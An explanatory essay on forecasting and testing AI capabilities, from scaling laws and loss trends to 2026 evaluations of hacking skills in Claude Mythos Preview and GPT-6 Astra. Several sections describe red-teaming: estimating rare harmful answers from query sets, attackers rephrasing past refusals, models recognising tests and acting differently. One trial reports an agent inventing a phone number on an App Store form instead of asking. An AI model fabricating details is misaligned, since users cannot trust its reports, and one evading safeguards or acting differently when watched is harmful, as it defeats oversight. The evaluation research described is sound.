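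An error of 2 points is hard to judge without a baseline, because most scores move little during a run. On MMLU, predicting the average score from earlier runs gave an error of 3.9 points. The S-shaped curve was only slightly better, at 3.6, and the neural network's error was 2.0. These forecasts, like Howe's, use the early part of a run. They could help a developer decide whether to stop the run or prepare particular tests, but by then the developer has chosen the model's size and data and paid for a fifth of the training.

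### How far small experiments can reach

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues showed how thoroughly small models need tuning, and were more optimistic about predicting loss than capabilities. With enough tuning, a law fitted to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. Extrapolating to much larger models was unreliable. When the researchers repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the loss floor varied widely.

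Two invented scaling laws, L = 1.8 + 1.2 × C^−0.10 and L = 1.0 + 2.0 × C^−0.054, show why that matters.

| Compute | Loss, first law | Loss, second law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 10× | 2.75 | 2.77 | 0.01 |
| 100× | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000× | 2.10 | 1.95 | 0.15 |

A developer with only the first three rows could not tell which law was right. If a skill appeared at a loss of 2.0, the largest model would have it under one law but not under the other.

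Even a perfect forecast of loss is useful only if a given loss corresponds to a given level of skill. Lourie and co-authors rely on evidence that it does, across different sizes, designs and settings, as long as the training data stay the same. A developer can therefore use small experiments to choose between two designs, because the one that reaches any given loss with less compute will also reach the matching skills with less compute. The developer can make this choice without knowing what those skills are, but someone writing a specification needs to know.

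### Trends that changed speed

All of these methods extend a trend, so they work only while the trend lasts. Averages over many tasks should be the safest to forecast, since Ganguli and colleagues expected general capability to grow smoothly even if particular skills did not. The research institute Epoch AI publishes such an average, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scores 126 on it and GPT-5 scores 150.

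Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year, while the reasoning line, which starts in September 2024, rises by 14. Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month, scored 162. A forecast based on the non-reasoning line would have been about 19 points too low, or nearly three years behind at that line's rate.

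It is not entirely clear why the rate changed, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power at the time of use in the same few months that they introduced written reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (April 2026). Some measures also did not speed up. Progress continued at the same rate on WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on that kind of task.

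The newer line gives a forecast of 170 for 1 January 2027, which anyone can check. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-holder runs from 166 to 176, a range equal to eight or nine months of progress, and it depends on the line staying straight. A forecaster who used the same method in the summer of 2024 would have had no reason to allow for growth of 14 points a year.

The rate at which pretraining loss fell changed later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models on its own code, starting with GPT-3.5. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% on the correct token.

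In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) fitted two straight lines to the 13 published loss figures. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would have taken almost seven years to fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76.

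The acceleration in METR's graph could have happened without a scaling law failing, because the graph plots loss against release date, while scaling laws relate loss to compute. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Its researchers may have forecast each loss accurately from small models. But if compute had kept growing by the same multiple each year, a single scaling law would have produced smaller improvements each year, because every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that remains above the floor. So either compute grew much faster than before or the training recipe improved, and a forecaster outside the company could not have known which was coming.

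In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the post, thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look larger. The sample of code was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement, which thezvi considers possible but unlikely.

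Even if the losses are right and OpenAI forecast every one of them, it could not have said in advance what the models would do. GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, and the model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, but OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those losses. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says the company may not be testing for them today.

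### Why a law fitted to one recipe may fail for the next

The constants in a scaling law are measured for a particular recipe, which includes the training text, the network's design and its settings. If a developer changes the recipe, the constants still describe models built with the old one. Hu, Pan and co-authors found that the error of their fixed formulas was about four times as large on model families with different data and designs as on repeat runs of a familiar recipe.

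Training recipes have changed a great deal. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han took a typical public model design and a typical public training dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. A developer with a scaling curve from 2019 who switched to 2025 data and changed nothing else would therefore have reached the score the curve predicted for 12 times as much compute. The largest of these models used 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than GPT-3, so the factors may differ for commercial models.

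A change in the training data is harder to allow for than a change in the model's design. If the design changes, a developer can train new small models, fit a new scaling law for loss, and still expect models with the same loss to have the same skills. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer safe to assume once the data change. They write that without either loss as a guide or reliable laws for task scores, small experiments have limited ability to predict what happens at large scale.

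Training after the base model is complete causes a different problem, because it can add skills without changing the pretraining loss at all. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling law paper, discussed this when he published his company's own loss curve. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

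| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so a forecast based on loss alone would have put it first, but it scores 12 points below o3.

The two changes of speed also happened at different times. The Epoch index began rising faster in September 2024, while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly. When the loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, record scores on the index stayed close to the existing trend line, at least through that summer. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.7, compared with 160.1 on the trend line. The index covers only models that Epoch could test, so it may have missed the effect of stronger models that companies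 had not yet released.

Developers can refit their curves for each new training recipe, and they need less compute to do this if they use better measures than loss. In one experiment, Patel and colleagues used very small models to rank 25 text datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. They matched the accuracy of direct testing with about 1/10,000 of the compute. This helps a developer choose training data, but the ranking depends on benchmarks the developer has already selected.

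## What tests of a finished model can and cannot show

Once training ends, a developer can run the new model on any task instead of extrapolating from smaller models. If the model answers 80% of a set of exam questions correctly, that is evidence that it can, whatever the scaling curves predicted. Negative results are harder to interpret, and a specification depends on them because it has to state what a product does not do. A model may fail to show a capability because it lacks it, or because testers left out the relevant task, tried it too few times, or asked in a way that did not bring the capability out.

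### Tasks that nobody tries

Testers can report only on the tasks they thought to include. This limit matters little for a kettle, which has few uses besides boiling water. But Ganguli and colleagues argue that the makers of a language model may be unaware of most of its capabilities even after training it.

A sensible test plan could miss most of what a product can do. Players could steer AI Dungeon, the fantasy game, on to any topic, so its makers could have tested thousands of quests without a single failure and still not known how it handled other subjects. Any company that builds a narrow product on a general model faces the same problem unless it also restricts what users can enter.

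Ganguli and colleagues also tried two uses that developers did not normally test language models for. In one experiment, the models worked as simple recommendation systems, and larger models did better, although they had seen very little data made for the purpose. In the other, the researchers gave models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. They believe nobody should use a language model for this, and chose it as a clear example of a harmful ability that could grow unnoticed with model size. A developer that would never sell such a service has little reason to measure how well its model could provide it.

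A developer can widen its tests by drawing on requests that people sent to earlier models. These requests give a fair picture of ordinary use, but they were written for a weaker product. People may ask for different things once they learn that the new model can do more. If customers can fine-tune the model on their own data, they can also add capabilities it lacked when the developer tested it.

### What a clean record proves

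Suppose that testers do think of a harmful behaviour, try to produce it many times and never see it. The result limits how common the behaviour can be, but it does not show that the behaviour never happens. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no occurrences in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

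(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without an occurrence, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 occurrences.

| Trials with no occurrence | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Occurrences in a billion uses at that rate |
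|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 3 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish these cases. A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses would not appear in 99% of tests with 10,000 trials, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day.

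The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that real use resembles the test. Testers can easily break the first assumption. If they run 100 prompts 100 times each, they have 10,000 outputs but only 100 prompts, so a failure that depends on unusual wording could affect up to 3% of prompts and still go undetected. The second assumption fails whenever someone is looking for a weakness. A person who wants instructions for making a poison will rephrase the request until something works, and a random sample of ordinary requests is weak evidence of that person's chance of success.

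### Forecasting rare failures from a smaller test

Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether they could use a small test to predict failures that did not occur during it. A model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. The researchers therefore measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows the behaviour being tested for. Two queries that both produce no harmful answer when tried once may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

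Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include more effective ones. The researchers found that the increase often follows a regular pattern:

−ln Q(n) = k × n^(−c)

Here Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, and k and c are constants fitted to the ten most effective queries in the test. The formula has the same shape as the one behind PassUntil, with the number of queries in place of model size. In an invented example, suppose that testers find a value of 0.01% for the top query in 100 and 0.1% for the top query in 1,000. The formula then gives:

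| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the top query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several of Anthropic's Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They then used small samples of the queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

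The forecasts are useful for deciding which risks need attention, but they are not precise. Across all the sample sizes tested, the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure the developer.

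Queries that rarely produce harmful answers can also pose a high risk when there are many of them. If 1,000 queries each have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries, and found that it could be high even when no single query often produced a harmful answer. A developer that checked only whether any prompt reliably defeated its safeguards would miss this risk.

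The researchers checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries. The formula can be applied to the millionfold increase from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses, but they did not test its accuracy over that range. They also drew the test and the larger set from the same source, so they did not study attackers who change their approach after each refusal. Like PassUntil, the method works only for a behaviour that testers have already thought of.

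### A prompt that revealed more

Even a thorough test can underestimate a model if the testers ask in the wrong way. In April and May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues, a team from Japan and Google, tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already selling through its programming interface. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), they report the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, with no solved examples. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the team then gave that text back to it and asked for the final answer.

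| Task | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith, arithmetic problems with several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three objects as people swap them | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The model's parameters were the same in both columns. A tester who asked only for direct answers could reasonably have reported that the model could not join the last letters of names, even though the product on sale could do it when the prompt included the phrase. The phrase helped most on problems that people solve in several steps, because it let the model do one short step at a time. It did not help on everyday knowledge, so testers cannot add it to every question and assume they have found the model's best score.

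Some low scores were mostly due to the form of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without the phrase when the researchers asked for the answer in one way and 54.3% when they used the words "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% mostly reflects answers in a form the scoring could not use. Some of the very low scores in older graphs of performance by model size might have had the same cause.

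### Gains without retraining

Step-by-step prompting turned out to be one of many ways to get more out of an existing model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, grouped the methods known by then into five kinds:

- giving the model tools, such as a calculator or web browser
- changing the prompt
- adding software that divides a task into parts and passes information between copies of the model
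- generating several answers and choosing the best
- fine-tuning on better data

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" compares methods of enhancing a trained model by how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after an enhancement as an ordinary model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. For instance, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least about 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the smaller model's original training.

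Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures are rough because they come from other people's experiments, and often only a minimum could be calculated. They also apply only to particular benchmarks, so a calculator that helps a model with arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in compute may not help it with translation.

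The low cost matters for a specification because it lets many people besides the developer improve a model after release. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of capability known to be dangerous. To set the size of that buffer, a developer would have to estimate the value of techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Tools and computing time

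Testers now usually examine models as agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps. The software that organises an agent's work and connects it to its tools is called a scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and combining what the agent finds. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

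On the harder of the two levels tested, the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points and another's by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a slightly different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. The results went against Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stronger model will show its full ability in whatever set-up is convenient.

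Earlier work found a similar gap in programming. Starace cites a 2025 finding by Pimpale and colleagues that the same Claude model solved 33% of a set of software problems with limited elicitation and 62.2% with more thorough elicitation. Both scores are accurate, but a specification that gave either one without describing the set-up would mislead a customer who used the other set-up.

The amount of computation a model can use during a test also affects the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, studied this by giving models far more tokens than testers usually allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks for their main experiment. They let each model submit up to 999 answers to a task and had it summarise its earlier work when its context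 window was nearly full.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software problems | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
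| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual token budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, even hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference. Larger budgets seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

The scoring was also generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, but a customer who does not know the answer may be unable to tell which one is right. In half the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. These scores are better evidence of what someone who can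 reliably check answers could achieve than of what an ordinary user would get.

If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its tests of hacking skills were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first, and these may matter most for safety.

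The number of tokens a model may use in a test can greatly change the result. AISI measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimated the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also made better use of the larger limit, so estimated progress over the past year was about 60% faster at that limit. A developer that keeps the old limit to make its results comparable may therefore underestimate its newest model the most.

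Tokens also get cheaper, so a task that was too expensive for the developer's testers may be affordable a year after release, even if nobody changes the model. A developer also cannot fill gaps in its tests by assuming that a new model keeps all the abilities of the old one. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

Published research is an uneven substitute for a developer's own tests. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined more than 18,000 papers that evaluated language models. In the typical paper they could score, the models were about 10 points behind the best available on the Epoch index, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart. The gap was 3.5 points in the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning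 was switched on. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a limit of the model or of the test.

### Trials on real tasks

Most of these tests are benchmarks, which have to be cheap enough to repeat and simple enough to score automatically. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this can make scores too high or too low. If testers can define a task precisely enough to score it, developers can train models on very similar tasks, and the score may rise without a matching gain on other tasks. Conversely, an agent may fail a benchmark because a website blocks automated visitors, even though the agent could do the rest of the work.

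Some researchers recommend adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task, usually with live websites and services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, as long as they record what they did. Researchers then read the agent's logs closely instead of reducing the result to a score. In one such project, Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run.

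For their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in how it handled the forms, certificates, privacy policy and review process than in the programming. They told the agent that it was taking part in an evaluation, because models sometimes recognise tests and may behave differently when they do. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

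People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of where to find its login details. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent would have passed a benchmark that recorded only success or failure. However, the logs showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

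The trial showed that an agent could do nearly all of this work, and no number of failures on simpler benchmarks could disprove that. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one success in one attempt is consistent at 95% confidence with a true success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are hard to repeat, cannot rank models reliably, and take experts a lot of time to judge. A developer could run only a few dozen before a release, so it would still have to choose which tasks were worth testing.

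### Best performance and reliable performance

Tests with larger budgets and real-world trials mostly measure the best a model can do. Someone assessing a dangerous capability needs to know this, because an attacker can try many times and keep the one answer that works. But a customer who wants to automate invoices needs to know how often the model gets an ordinary case right, and a model that can prove difficult theorems may still make mistakes on very easy tasks.

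Google researchers built a benchmark to measure this second quantity. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) describes 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question several times on 18 models to compare whether a model ever succeeded with whether it succeeded consistently.

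The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they got at least one right answer in every group. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

We should expect some drop from chance alone, by the same arithmetic that lowers exact-match scores on long answers. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right 89% of the time and twenty in a row only 54% of the time. A single-try score of 97% is therefore a poor basis for promising a customer that a twenty-step process will work.

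The benchmark does not show how often a model will fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues dropped any starting question that all five models they tried answered correctly in all four attempts, which made the test harder. They also limited it to single replies without outside tools. The benchmark is more useful for showing where models make mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A developer could use this finding to add a warning to a specification, for instance against relying on the model to count objects in photographs.

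The researchers based their categories on failures that users had posted on social media after earlier models came out, then wrote new questions to test the same weaknesses. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved substantially on the benchmark over the preceding six months, and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

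## What developers found when testing models in 2026

Companies decide what to release based on tests like these, usually under time pressure. Four cases from 2026 show what companies and outside testers expected, what they found and what the companies then did. The cases concern Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and weaknesses in cryptography that both companies found with unreleased models.

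### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes early signs, before training finished, that this model's general capabilities would be very strong. The company was worried enough to arrange a 24-hour review of the model's conduct before staff could use it widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. Staff began using a first version on 24 February.

Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale. It gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction, so the decision rested on judgement about what the tests meant.

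AISI also tested the model. The main exercise in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed it.

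The number of complete attacks rose from none to three, while the average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third. All-or-nothing scoring would produce roughly this pattern. If every step had the same chance of success and an attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would mean a success rate of 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 would mean 97.6%. The share of complete attacks would rise from 21% to 46%. The real shares were lower, perhaps because the models got stuck on a few hard steps.

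AISI later received a newer snapshot of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners received the stronger version in April. AISI's first published results therefore understated the capabilities of the product Anthropic shipped.

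### How far the model departed from earlier trends

Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch index to check whether its models had begun to improve faster. It plotted the scores of its record-setting models by date, fitted one line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean no change in the rate of improvement. Anthropic tried the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

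An invented example shows why the choice of break matters. If six models, released at equal intervals, score 100, 104, 108, 112, 117 and 127, a break at the fourth model gives lines through the end points of each segment with slopes of 4 and 7.5 points per release, a ratio of about 1.9. With a break at the fifth, the slopes are 4.25 and 10, a ratio of about 2.4, and the second slope depends entirely on the newest model's gain.

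The newest score was also the least certain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. To guard against seeing a break in the trend at every new release, Anthropic repeated the analysis for past release dates, using only the data available at the time. It attributes the faster progress to advances by its human researchers but keeps the details confidential. It does not know whether the pace will continue. The analysis is reasonable evidence that extending the earlier trend would have given too low a forecast. But Anthropic could run it only after scoring the finished model, and the index measures general capability rather than hacking.

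AISI had been separately tracking models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they could reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not calculate precisely by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt.

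Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the leap, so Epoch AI collected the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, its score would have been expected in about November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, and they were right that those two were close.

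The evidence on finding unknown flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model brought a large gain in exploit development, but that any gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear.

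### The dispute over whether the hacking skills were emergent

Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview in these hacking skills, and that the skills followed from general improvements. If so, this is close to what Ganguli and colleagues had feared, a dangerous capability that appears while the developer is working on something else.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, though this is only a suspicion. Hacking suits that method well because a computer can check whether an attack worked, there is plenty of free software to practise on, and companies already had the equipment for training models on programming tasks. Mythos Preview's gains seemed largest in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. Targeted training would explain that pattern more easily than a larger model would.

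That argument shows that direct training would have been practical, but not that Anthropic did it. The uneven gains are weak evidence that it did, because getting better at programming and at working independently for longer could also help a model more with hacking than with, for example, general knowledge.

Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thought that if progress in reasoning and autonomy was behind the gains, similar gains could appear in several companies' models in quick succession, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. They did appear in two companies' models, which fits Anthropic's account but would also fit if both companies had begun training on hacking tasks.

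Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so testing whether Mythos Preview's skills are emergent requires comparing it with smaller models of the same design. The public comparisons are with older Claude models and rivals, which differ in training as well as size. They can show that its skills exceeded a trend over time, but not that those skills were absent below some scale. To test whether training on hacking tasks explains the skills, Anthropic would have to take one base model and train it further with and without those tasks.

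The answer matters for forecasting. A company that trains a model to hack can list hacking among the intended functions and prepare tests for it. If models pick up the skill by learning to program well, every company that builds a programming assistant needs those tests, even one with no interest in cybersecurity. It is therefore sensible for a developer that does not know which account is right to test for hacking.

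### Zero Energy

By the time OpenAI had trained its next generation, AISI had replaced its solved network with a much harder one called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in for models to find.

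AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models achieved the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
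| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. This is one of the few cases in which outside experts made a prediction about a new model and learned within months that it was wrong.

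The result has several limits. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no people responding to alarms, and that AISI had switched off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

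On the other hand, the models might have performed better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a statement quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave some doubt about reliability, since they are consistent at 95% confidence with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

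### Whether partial progress was visible

The jump from no successes to success every time may only look like an emergent capability because "solved" is an all-or-nothing metric. GPT-5.6 Sol might have come close in every run and still scored zero. Knowing how far it got before failing would settle the question, but the reported result is only that it never finished.

Tests that give partial credit or consist of many separate tasks offer indirect evidence. The security company Irregular tested both models, and OpenAI published its own scores in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The single-skill tests in the table below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

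| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, single tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Simulated network attacks, single tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, single tasks | 85% | 100% |
| ExploitGym, exploiting known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
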